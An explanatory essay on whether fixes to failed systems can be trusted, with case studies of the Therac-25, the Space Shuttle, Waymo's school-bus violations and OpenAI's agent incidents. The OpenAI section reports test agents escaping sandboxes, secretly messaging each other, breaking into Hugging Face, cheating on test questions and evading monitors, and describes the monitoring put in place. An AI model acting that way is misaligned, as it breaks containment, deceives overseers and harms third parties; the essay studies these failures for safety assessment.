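# Evidence that a new system avoids past failures

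## What it means to say a system has learned from its failures

When a machine or program fails and does harm, the organisation behind it usually investigates, changes something, and puts the system back into use with an assurance that the failure will not happen again. Makers of aircraft, medical devices, reactor controls and AI models give such assurances. A short way to give one is to say that the system has learned from its failures. This is a figure of speech, except perhaps when an AI model has been trained further. It means that people have learned something, or think they have, and have changed the system accordingly.

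Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can rely on complex systems, covers whether anyone should believe that an altered system has learned from its failures before it goes back into use. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, give the field's original definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" is important because a system may be free of its old defect before anyone has good grounds for saying so. Littlewood (2000) similarly points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that some systems have proved extremely reliable in use, but that knowing this afterwards is very different from claiming it beforehand.

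### Failures, faults and fixes

In a hypothetical example, a company runs small delivery robots on a town's pavements. One afternoon, a robot fails to stop at a crossing and rolls into the road as a car approaches. From the recording, the engineers conclude that low sun had blinded the camera, and they write a patch that stops the robot whenever glare washes out the picture. When they replay the recording, the patched robot stops, and the company announces that its robots have learned from the accident.

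The roll into the road is a failure, meaning an occasion when the system does something it must not do or doesn't do something it must. A fault is the defect in design, code, training or procedure that produces failures under some conditions, and it can lie dormant for years until those conditions occur. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. The qualifiers are warranted because investigators infer a fault from its effects and can infer the wrong one. The same taxonomy also counts it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification, so showing that a system behaved as designed does not show that it didn't fail.

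A fix is a change made to remove a fault or stop it from causing failures. A recurrence is a failure of the same kind after the fix, whether it comes from the same fault or another. For example, if a robot ends up in front of a car and, after the fix, another robot ends up in front of another car, the second failure is a recurrence even if a different line of code caused it.

A program that failed on some input will generally fail on it again until someone removes the fault. Littlewood argues that software failures can still be described in terms of probability, because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. That depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommend choosing test cases in proportion to those frequencies.

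Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest using the probability of failure on demand for a system that has to act only occasionally, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. This is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is called on to act. The software protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to achieve a probability of one in a thousand.

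For the robot, a demand is an arrival at a crossing when a car is coming. Suppose that before the patch it fails on one demand in ten when the sun is low, and on one in 10,000 otherwise. If the sun is low on 1% of demands, the probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about one in 900. In a town farther north, where the sun is low on 20% of demands, the same robot with the same software fails on about one demand in 50.

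### Five separate claims

The company's announcement sounds like one statement, but it contains five:

1. The engineers identified the cause correctly.
2. The change removes that cause.
3. The change also covers other failures of the same kind.
4. The change introduces no new failure of comparable harm.
5. The version and conditions in the tests are those of actual use.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other four are true, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

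The diagnosis may be wrong. Perhaps the camera detected the car despite the sun, but the brake command went out late because the robot's processor was busy uploading video. The patch could then fix the glare problem and every other way a robot could miss a car, do no harm elsewhere, and be deployed exactly as tested, and the next robot that uploads video at a busy crossing would still roll into the road. Such causes are easy to overlook because, as Littlewood notes, software failures are often hard to reproduce when they depend on such things as the activity of other programs in the same computer. Evidence about the diagnosis comes from the investigation, which can show whether engineers can make the failure appear and disappear by adding and removing the suspected cause, which other explanations fit the same recording, and what rules them out. The successful replay is very weak evidence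 for the diagnosis, because a patch that halts the robot in low sun will pass it whatever caused the accident.

A correct diagnosis can also lead to a patch that is too weak. Suppose sun glare did cause the failure, and the patch halts the robot when glare covers 60% of the picture, as it did in the recording. If the camera already stops detecting cars at 40%, the patch hasn't removed the cause. The natural evidence of removal is a regression test, a test kept from an earlier failure and rerun on each new version, provided the engineers run it across the whole range of the cause and not just at the recorded value. It also helps to ask what kind of change they made. Avizienis and colleagues observe that maintainers often isolate a fault with a workaround or a patch before they remove it, and a company can easily announce the workaround as though it were the removal.

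Coverage is a broader question, because the patch may handle the sun at every strength and still leave the robot unable to pick out a car through rain on the lens. A program that handles one situation correctly is not guaranteed to handle similar ones. According to Musa and Ackerman, an input on which a program succeeds may differ from one on which it fails by a single bit among thousands. The useful evidence here is therefore the system's results on held-out variants, which are changed forms of the old failure's conditions that the people who made the fix did not see.

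A fix can also do harm. The patched robot halts whenever glare washes out the picture, so it could stop halfway across the road in front of a lorry. Littlewood and Strigini compare this with mechanical structures, where reinforcing one part can redirect strain to another part that wasn't designed to bear it. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, says that attempted fixes commonly introduce new faults. This is serious for safety because the damage has no upper limit. The system's history up to its last failure gives no evidence of what the latest change did, so Littlewood concludes that it is conservative to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only its failure-free operation since the repair.

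Deciding what counts as "comparable harm" takes some judgement. Late parcels would not count, but many changes replace one danger with another. A new alarm system may miss fewer emergencies but give more false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini point out that its effect on the overall risk then depends partly on responders' training. Evidence on new harm comes from repeating the old checks after the correction, working out what else the changed part affects and, most importantly, running the whole system for a long time.

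Finally, what the company says about the robot on its test street may not hold for the fleet. The programmers may have lost part of the patch when they merged it with a new route planner before release, or the fleet may have a cheaper camera. Littlewood asks for tests of the version "as delivered", and adds that no current method can use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on judging software by its record in use, sets stricter conditions. The software must stay exactly the same throughout, with no updates, the operating conditions must be exactly those of the intended use, and whoever kept the record must have detected every failure. Much of the evidence on this claim is therefore paperwork showing which build ran in the tests, which build is in the robots, and how the test situations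 compare with the operational profile.

### What the developers' confidence is worth

The developers' confidence is often the first evidence to reach the public. It counts as evidence because they know the design, have the logs, and have usually seen many similar faults. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a survey of what psychological research implies for safety assessment, Strigini (1996) expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding design errors, because people are good at noticing cues that something is wrong. Littlewood points to recent civil aircraft, whose safety records in service confirmed the claims engineers had made in advance, but also to the Ariane 5 rocket, where no less competent engineers were wrong.

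One reason for caution is that the people judging the fix are the same people who missed the fault. Strigini describes plant operators who form a wrong diagnosis in an emergency and then explain away whatever contradicts it, for example by deciding that the sensors must be faulty. The right diagnosis may have to come from someone who never believed the wrong one, such as an operator on the next shift. An engineer who has settled on glare as the cause of a failure could similarly explain away a puzzling timestamp in the log.

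Developers also test for the problems they thought of. Omissions are hard to find because an incomplete list looks much like a complete one, and experts may not notice types of flaws they have never met. People can even misjudge how well their own checking works. Strigini reports an experiment by Basili and Green in which software engineers consistently believed that they found more bugs by running a program than by reading it, although they found more by reading, according to the experiment's log. He adds, only as an anecdote, that programmers who have just fixed a bug are often wrongly convinced that the program is now correct.

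Developers also gain from releasing a system, which brings in revenue, ends an embarrassment and frees people for other work. This can affect their judgment even if nobody lies, because the hopeful reading of ambiguous results is also the convenient one. Strigini excludes dishonesty from his survey, so the weaknesses he lists would exist even in a company with nothing to gain.

Strigini admits that his selection of psychological sources favours the pessimistic view, and most of the experiments used lay people. The results for experts are scattered. In one striking study, engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters, and the true height lay between them, outside the 95% confidence limits of both groups. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who came to expert intuition from rival traditions, agreed that the feeling of being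 right is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Accuracy depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

By that standard, the developers' confidence deserves more weight on some of the five claims than on others. Programmers find out within minutes whether a patch stops the old failure on replay, and they do this hundreds of times in a career. They may find out years later, or never, whether a patch covers failures nobody has yet seen or has created a rare new one, so they have had little chance to become good at predicting either. When the claim is of very high reliability, Strigini thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who says the system will fall short than one who says it will succeed, since the doubter may have watched such projects fail. He suggests checking whether a confident expert has usually been right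 before, and whether they can lay out their reasoning for someone else to examine. The formal way to lay it out is a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding direct proof can go too far. Civil aircraft flight controls must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can demonstrate this rate before a system has had a great deal of operational use. An authority that insisted on direct proof would have to refuse every new flight control system, including those that protect against pilot error.

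Refusing a new system leaves something else in use, which may be worse. Their example is surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the present risk, and it might operate where surgeons cannot. Littlewood's 1996 essay mentions drastic operations on terminally ill patients that may be possible only with computer assistance, where even a low chance of success may be better than the status quo.

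The delivery company could make the same argument. If its fleet meets 10,000 approaching cars a month and fails once in 900, it should expect about eleven robots in the road each month. A patch that halves the rate would prevent five or six of these failures for each month that testing is cut short. But this holds only if the old robots keep running during testing. If the company parks them and sends the parcels by bicycle, waiting only makes the parcels late. The argument also depends on the patch being an improvement, which is still in dispute, and a patch that is probably better may still have a small chance of being far worse. The numerical value of confidence in an improvement depends heavily on the old system's record.

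When the evidence falls short of a reliability target, a lower target sometimes turns out to be enough. The target for the Sizewell B protection software was originally one failure in 10,000 demands. The consensus was that the evidence from the production process, extensive testing and analysis of the code supported a claim of only one in 1,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough, because a much simpler hard-wired backup system could handle most demands. Littlewood thought this somewhat fortunate, because by then extending the backup would have considerably delayed the project.

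## Four cases in which the assurance was given and the failure came back

The four cases involve very different systems: a radiation machine, a spacecraft, a fleet of driverless taxis and a group of AI models. In each case, people investigated a failure, changed something, told others they had dealt with the problem, and then had another failure of the same kind. They went wrong at different points among the five claims, and sometimes the diagnosis was correct.

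### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. It treated shallow tumours with a spread-out electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge overdose. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

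An older model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. When the company analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure.

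On 26 July 1985, a Therac-25 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a patient an overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it. They suspected one of the microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer, since a brief fault there could have let the beam come on with the turntable out of place. By September they had made changes to deal with this, and they told users that the machine was now safer, claiming that the hazard was at least 100,000 times smaller.

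Nobody had shown that a switch caused the overdose. At best, the figure of five orders of magnitude described how much better the altered machine would cope with a faulty switch. If the machines in use had together been producing one overdose a year, an improvement that large should have reduced the rate to one in 100,000 years. That December, a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, gave another patient an overdose.

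Others had wanted more than a better switch. In September, an independent consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position separately. In November, Canada's radiation protection authority asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks and changes to the software. The clinic's lawyer was still requesting the potentiometer in January.

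AECL's confidence also led it, like Strigini's plant operators, to explain away evidence against its diagnosis. When the Yakima clinic wrote about a possible overdose, the company replied in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had investigated one at Hamilton seven months before. In March, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. AECL again said an overdose was impossible and suggested that the hospital had an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, a second patient there received an overdose.

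This time, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the failure, and the fault was in the software. Operators sometimes typed the code for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected the entry. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the program picked up the new entry while another kept the old one. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons, but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. Someone who typed slowly would never trigger it, which helps explain how AECL's testing could have missed it.

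As an immediate workaround, AECL told users to disable the key that moved the cursor back. On 17 January 1987, the Yakima machine gave a second patient an overdose because of a different fault. During setup, the program used a number to record whether it still had to check the turntable's position. Zero meant no, and any other value meant yes. The program added one to this number on every pass through the setup routine, but stored it in a single byte, which can hold only the values from 0 to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. If the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, the program skipped the check, and the full beam came on with the turntable out of place. AECL could correct this by having the program set the number to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one.

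The assurance after Hamilton failed because the diagnosis was wrong. Nobody has ever established which software error caused that overdose. After Tyler the diagnosis was right, since people could reproduce the failure at will. But correcting the race condition did not fix the fault in the counter, so the claim that the correction covered other failures of the same kind was wrong.

In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian counterpart told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, a restriction that lasted until August. AECL's redesign included the potentiometer and a circuit that shut off the beam if a single pulse delivered too much radiation. Both worked independently of the software, so patients' safety no longer depended on finding every software fault.

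Hardware interlocks had already prevented injuries on the older Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, AECL learned that the Therac-20's software had related faults, but they had injured nobody because the interlocks stopped the beam. Anyone who took the machine's clean record as evidence that its software was safe would have been misled, because the record depended on the interlocks.

### The Space Shuttle, 1986 and 2003

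On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters had stiffened in the cold, and hot gas had escaped through the joint. The Rogers commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, found that the joint was poorly designed and that NASA, because of how it made launch decisions, had not given enough weight to engineers' warnings about it.

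Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that their estimates ran from about one in 100 to one in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at a risk of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimates.

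Feynman also objected to the reasoning behind the managers' confidence. On earlier flights, gas had eroded the O-rings, in one case through a third of the radius. NASA called this a safety factor of three, because the erosion would have had to go three times as deep to cut through the ring. But the designers had never meant the rings to erode. Feynman took the erosion as a sign that something was wrong, and he thought the safe return of those flights gave little reason to expect that the next one would return safely.

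NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office and resumed flights in September 1988, assuring the public that it had acted on the commission's recommendations. It had good evidence for the physical repair, because engineers could test the new joint on the ground. Its evidence for the organisational repair was mostly the new offices and procedures, and later a run of 87 safe flights. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the chance of losing a shuttle had still been one in 100 on each flight, the probability of 87 safe flights in a row would have been 0.99 to the power of 87, or about 42%.

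On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and another seven astronauts died. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, contrary to the design requirements, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not corrected the institutional failings that led to the loss of Challenger.

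Whether Columbia counts as a recurrence depends on what "the same kind of failure" means. O-rings played no part in it, and NASA lost no shuttle to the redesigned joint in the 110 flights after Challenger, so its assurance about the joints was true. But the Rogers commission had also named the handling of warnings as a cause, and NASA's changes had not removed that cause. Engineers can check for a leaking joint by firing a booster on a stand in cold conditions, but they have no equivalent test of whether managers under schedule pressure will act on an awkward warning.

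### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but some of Waymo's driverless taxis did not. Cameras on buses in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo taxis between the first day of school, 19 August 2025, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In Atlanta, the school district had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

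The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October because of an incident in Atlanta, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then steered around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

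Waymo's engineers blamed a conflict between waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that the company's software has features to stop its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. These features were not new, but Waymo says that they caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The company deployed that release widely in mid-September.

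The diagnosis was specific and plausible, but it didn't fit all the violations. Atlanta's reports went back to May, months before the release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the 19 violations there need another explanation. The defect Waymo described affected cars that had stopped or were stopping, but the Austin district's head of transportation says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that some of the cars did not stop at all.

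On 5 November, Waymo told Austin ISD that it had made "certain software updates" to improve its cars' behaviour around school buses, according to emails quoted in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district took this to mean that the updates were in place and would resolve the problem. On 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five more violations had occurred since. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets at the beginning and end of the school day.

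These five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they appear, because the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November, the date of its letter, and finished on 17 November. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, so all five fell within the rollout. But Waymo's assurance came too early for the district to rely on. For up to twelve days after the letter, some cars did not have the version Waymo had tested, so the fifth claim, that the tested version was the one in use, was not yet true of the whole fleet.

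In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email written for NHTSA on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had an appropriate fix and whether it would file a recall. On 1 December, after Waymo had finished rolling out its update, there was another violation in Austin. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* concluded that the changes had not solved the problem. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally registered the update, which all of them already had, so none had to be brought in.

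Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers in this important area". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company still considered the fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service during school hours.

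Waymo offered little public evidence for this. Its recall filing mentions "successful validation" of the update but doesn't describe the tests. Peña also cited a record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, but such crashes are a different kind of failure from illegally passing a bus. Comparing Waymo with human drivers on that failure would require the number of illegal passes per bus encountered. Drivers in Austin commit over 7,000 such violations a year, School Transportation News reported, but they vastly outnumber Waymo cars.

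By late January 2026, the Austin total had reached 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). One of these later violations had a cause that no change to the stopping rule would have fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, as did five other vehicles, and nobody crashed.

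As far as these facts show, the car's software waited, as it was meant to after the update. A person gave the wrong answer, but that person was part of the system Waymo had put on the road, and for children at the kerb the failure was the same as before. The third claim, coverage, failed here because Waymo had addressed one reason why a car might move off too soon, but there was at least one other.

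It is still unclear whether the update fully removed even the cause that Waymo had diagnosed. The NTSB's account is a preliminary report, issued on 3 March 2026, and no final report appears to have followed by early November. The agency had expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its findings on the probable cause are due in early 2027.

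On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been an adequate remedy. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera catches it.

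### OpenAI's agents, July to October 2026

OpenAI tests unreleased models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps using software tools.

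OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a repair that failed before the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared internal service. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its tests. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and were again leaving messages for one another without permission. The attack began within the week.

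The repair was based on an incomplete diagnosis. The leaders who responded to the outage dealt with a damaged service and stolen credentials, but missed that agents were working together to get around their restrictions. Another team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. That information would have corrected the diagnosis, but the leaders did not know how significant it was.

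After the attack, OpenAI investigated much more thoroughly, looking at why the agents had acted as they did as well as at the gaps in its security. It found that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat by finding answers to test questions, and that they rarely gave up, even on questions that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that it had run these tests without several of the protections it used in its public products.

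OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it now required stronger isolation for code written by models and automated monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. Staff were to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watched. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new protocols as measures to prevent a loss of control in future training.

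OpenAI worded its assurance more carefully than AECL had. It said that some of the work was unfinished and many tasks remained on hold, and a week later it warned that future incidents might not resemble this one. But it made the specific claim that it had designed its network controls so that breaking through one barrier would not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet.

Some of the published evidence came from re-examining the July attack. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same hacking test when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. Both results are useful, but like replaying the recording of the delivery robot's accident, they test against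 a failure that has already happened. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to make the monitors in its investigation better at detecting that kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors include these improvements, their success on the July records gives little idea of how well they would detect an escape that looks different.

On 20 September, an agent in training on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had acknowledged since announcing the August measures. In its technical report of 25 September, which Kahn quotes, OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The company again paused the training of its most capable models.

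This was a minor event compared with the July attack. The agent gained limited access, and OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The pause seems to have begun the same day, whereas in July the agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before a security alert led to an investigation. That is some evidence that the company was responding faster. It was still a recurrence, because a model in a sandbox had again reached the internet without permission.

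OpenAI later attributed the September escape to a configuration error, whereas in July the agents had used previously unknown software flaws. The assurance therefore failed on coverage. It may also have failed on the claim that test conditions match actual use, since well-designed isolation doesn't protect a training run that someone has configured differently. The published accounts don't make clear which of the August controls, if any, applied to this run.

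The company decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to defeat the defences. It used teams of AI agents as the testers. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, but they found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from the monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

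These results count against the August assurance more than the September escape did, because a single escape might have been bad luck. A few days of deliberate searching found several more ways out, so the defences still had many gaps after the company had spent weeks strengthening them. The search also counts in favour of the October version, but the repairs that followed it were themselves new changes. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

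The list of failures may also be incomplete, so OpenAI can't yet be sure what its fix has to cover. Since July, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Nobody outside the company knew about most of this activity at the time of the August announcement. Kahn adds that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not replied to requests for comment.

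### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

People remember these cases because the fix failed. If AECL had been right about the microswitch, the Hamilton overdose would be little known today, and few people would study the letter the company sent to users. Even within the shuttle case, NASA's successful repair of the booster joint gets far less attention than the loss of Columbia.

Suppose two industries each make 1,000 fixes, and 40 of them fail in one industry and 400 in the other. You could find four striking stories of failure in either industry. The stories would read much the same, so a reader couldn't tell from them that an assurance was ten times as likely to be wrong in the second industry.

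The same problem affects the warning signs, because reading only about disasters makes every feature of a disaster look like a cause. Engineers often have to act on a fault they can't reproduce, and some of those fixes must work, even though AECL's failure to reproduce the Hamilton overdose looks damning now. To find out how much worse a fix's chances are when nobody can reproduce the failure, one would have to compare all such fixes, including the successful ones, with fixes for failures that people could reproduce.

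Some fixes also fail without anyone finding out, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Leveson and Turner note that details of serious engineering mistakes are hard to obtain because companies fear liability and lost business, and they had to rely heavily on lawsuits and government agency files. Austin's evidence exists because the school buses carried cameras. A failed fix in an unregulated product, with no camera and no lawsuit, may never become publicly known, so it would be wrong to assume that the famous examples exaggerate the problem.

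These four cases show that a failure can come back after a confident diagnosis, a large calculated improvement, a long run of safe flights, a formal recall or an expensive set of new safeguards, so none of these guarantees that a fix has worked. Estimating how often failures come back would require studies that choose which fixes to follow before knowing how they turned out.

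## How often fixes fail

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in three open-source operating systems (Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSolaris) and a commercial one that had been developed over 12 years. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users.

These rates are minimums, and they already allow for ordinary testing, because the incorrect fixes reached users despite whatever checks the developers ran before release. So a company's claim that it tested and reviewed its fix is no reason to expect a lower failure rate, unless its checks were better than usual.

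Timing bugs like the Therac-25's race condition were the hardest to fix, and developers got 39% of these fixes wrong. Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed incorrect fixes often didn't know the code well enough, and that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on those files before. But newcomers are riskier only if they make less than 27% of the correct fixes.

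*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software practitioner's summary of the study, adds that almost half of the mistakes were serious, causing crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security holes. It lists time pressure and narrow attention among the main causes of the mistakes. Developers often don't look for other places that need the same change, and testers concentrate on showing that the reported problem has gone.

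### Why the counts differ

Other counts give different rates, partly because they count different things. *RippleGUItester* (2026), a paper on software testing, reports that 11,910 changes to the Firefox web browser, or 12.2% of all changes, introduced new bugs even though developers had tested and reviewed them. These changes include new features as well as fixes. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs go undetected and others are never traced to the change that caused them. Capers Jones, a software quality specialist quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes*, says about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

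*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined 100 randomly chosen fixes to deep-learning code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Of these, 29 removed the original bug but introduced a different one. Only about 7% of the new bugs were of the same type as the old, so a test for the old bug would have been a poor way to find them.

The lowest figure comes from public records of security flaws. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) found 25,113 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source software with public patches. Of these, 1,646 listed more than one patch, many for harmless reasons such as the need to patch several versions of a program. But in 641 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. Together, these cases are about 3% of the total.

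One of the incomplete patches was for a Linux file system that read a count from the disk without checking whether it was too large. The patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could appear negative and pass the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. In another case, a device name with illegal characters could crash Linux. A developer added a check on the name but misread the result of the checking function, and the patched system rejected most valid names.

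The 3% figure probably greatly underestimates how often security fixes fail, because it includes a failure only if somebody lists the later patch under the same record. If the second patch gets its own record, the first looks like a success. Qi and colleagues found no record issued after 2020 in which the first patch had introduced a new vulnerability, and they note that this coincides with a change in how the record-keepers assign new records. That change seems a more likely explanation than developers having stopped making this mistake.

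The records are more useful for showing how long incomplete fixes last. Among the 518 incomplete fixes with a recorded interval, developers issued the last patch within a day in 336 cases, but took more than a month in 37. Qi and colleagues also tried seven machine-learning vulnerability detectors on code from before and after the final patch, and every one was wrong more than half the time. They left out large language models, whose training data might have included the answers.

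### The fix effectiveness factor

All these studies classify fixes as right or wrong, but a fix can also work partly. For example, a patch for glare might make the robot stop only when the glare is strong. Reliability engineers describe partial fixes with a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction of a fault's failure rate that a fix removes.

Suppose a fault causes 10 failures a year and the fix has a factor of 0.7. The fix removes seven failures a year and leaves three. If it also introduces a new fault that causes one failure a year, the two faults together will cause four failures a year. The factor describes only the old fault, so engineers have to count the new one separately.

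According to the *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a guide from the reliability software company ReliaSoft, a corrective action rarely eliminates a type of failure entirely, so a factor of 1 is a strong claim. When AECL said that its changes to the Therac-25 had made the hazard at least 100,000 times smaller, it was in effect claiming a factor of at least 0.99999.

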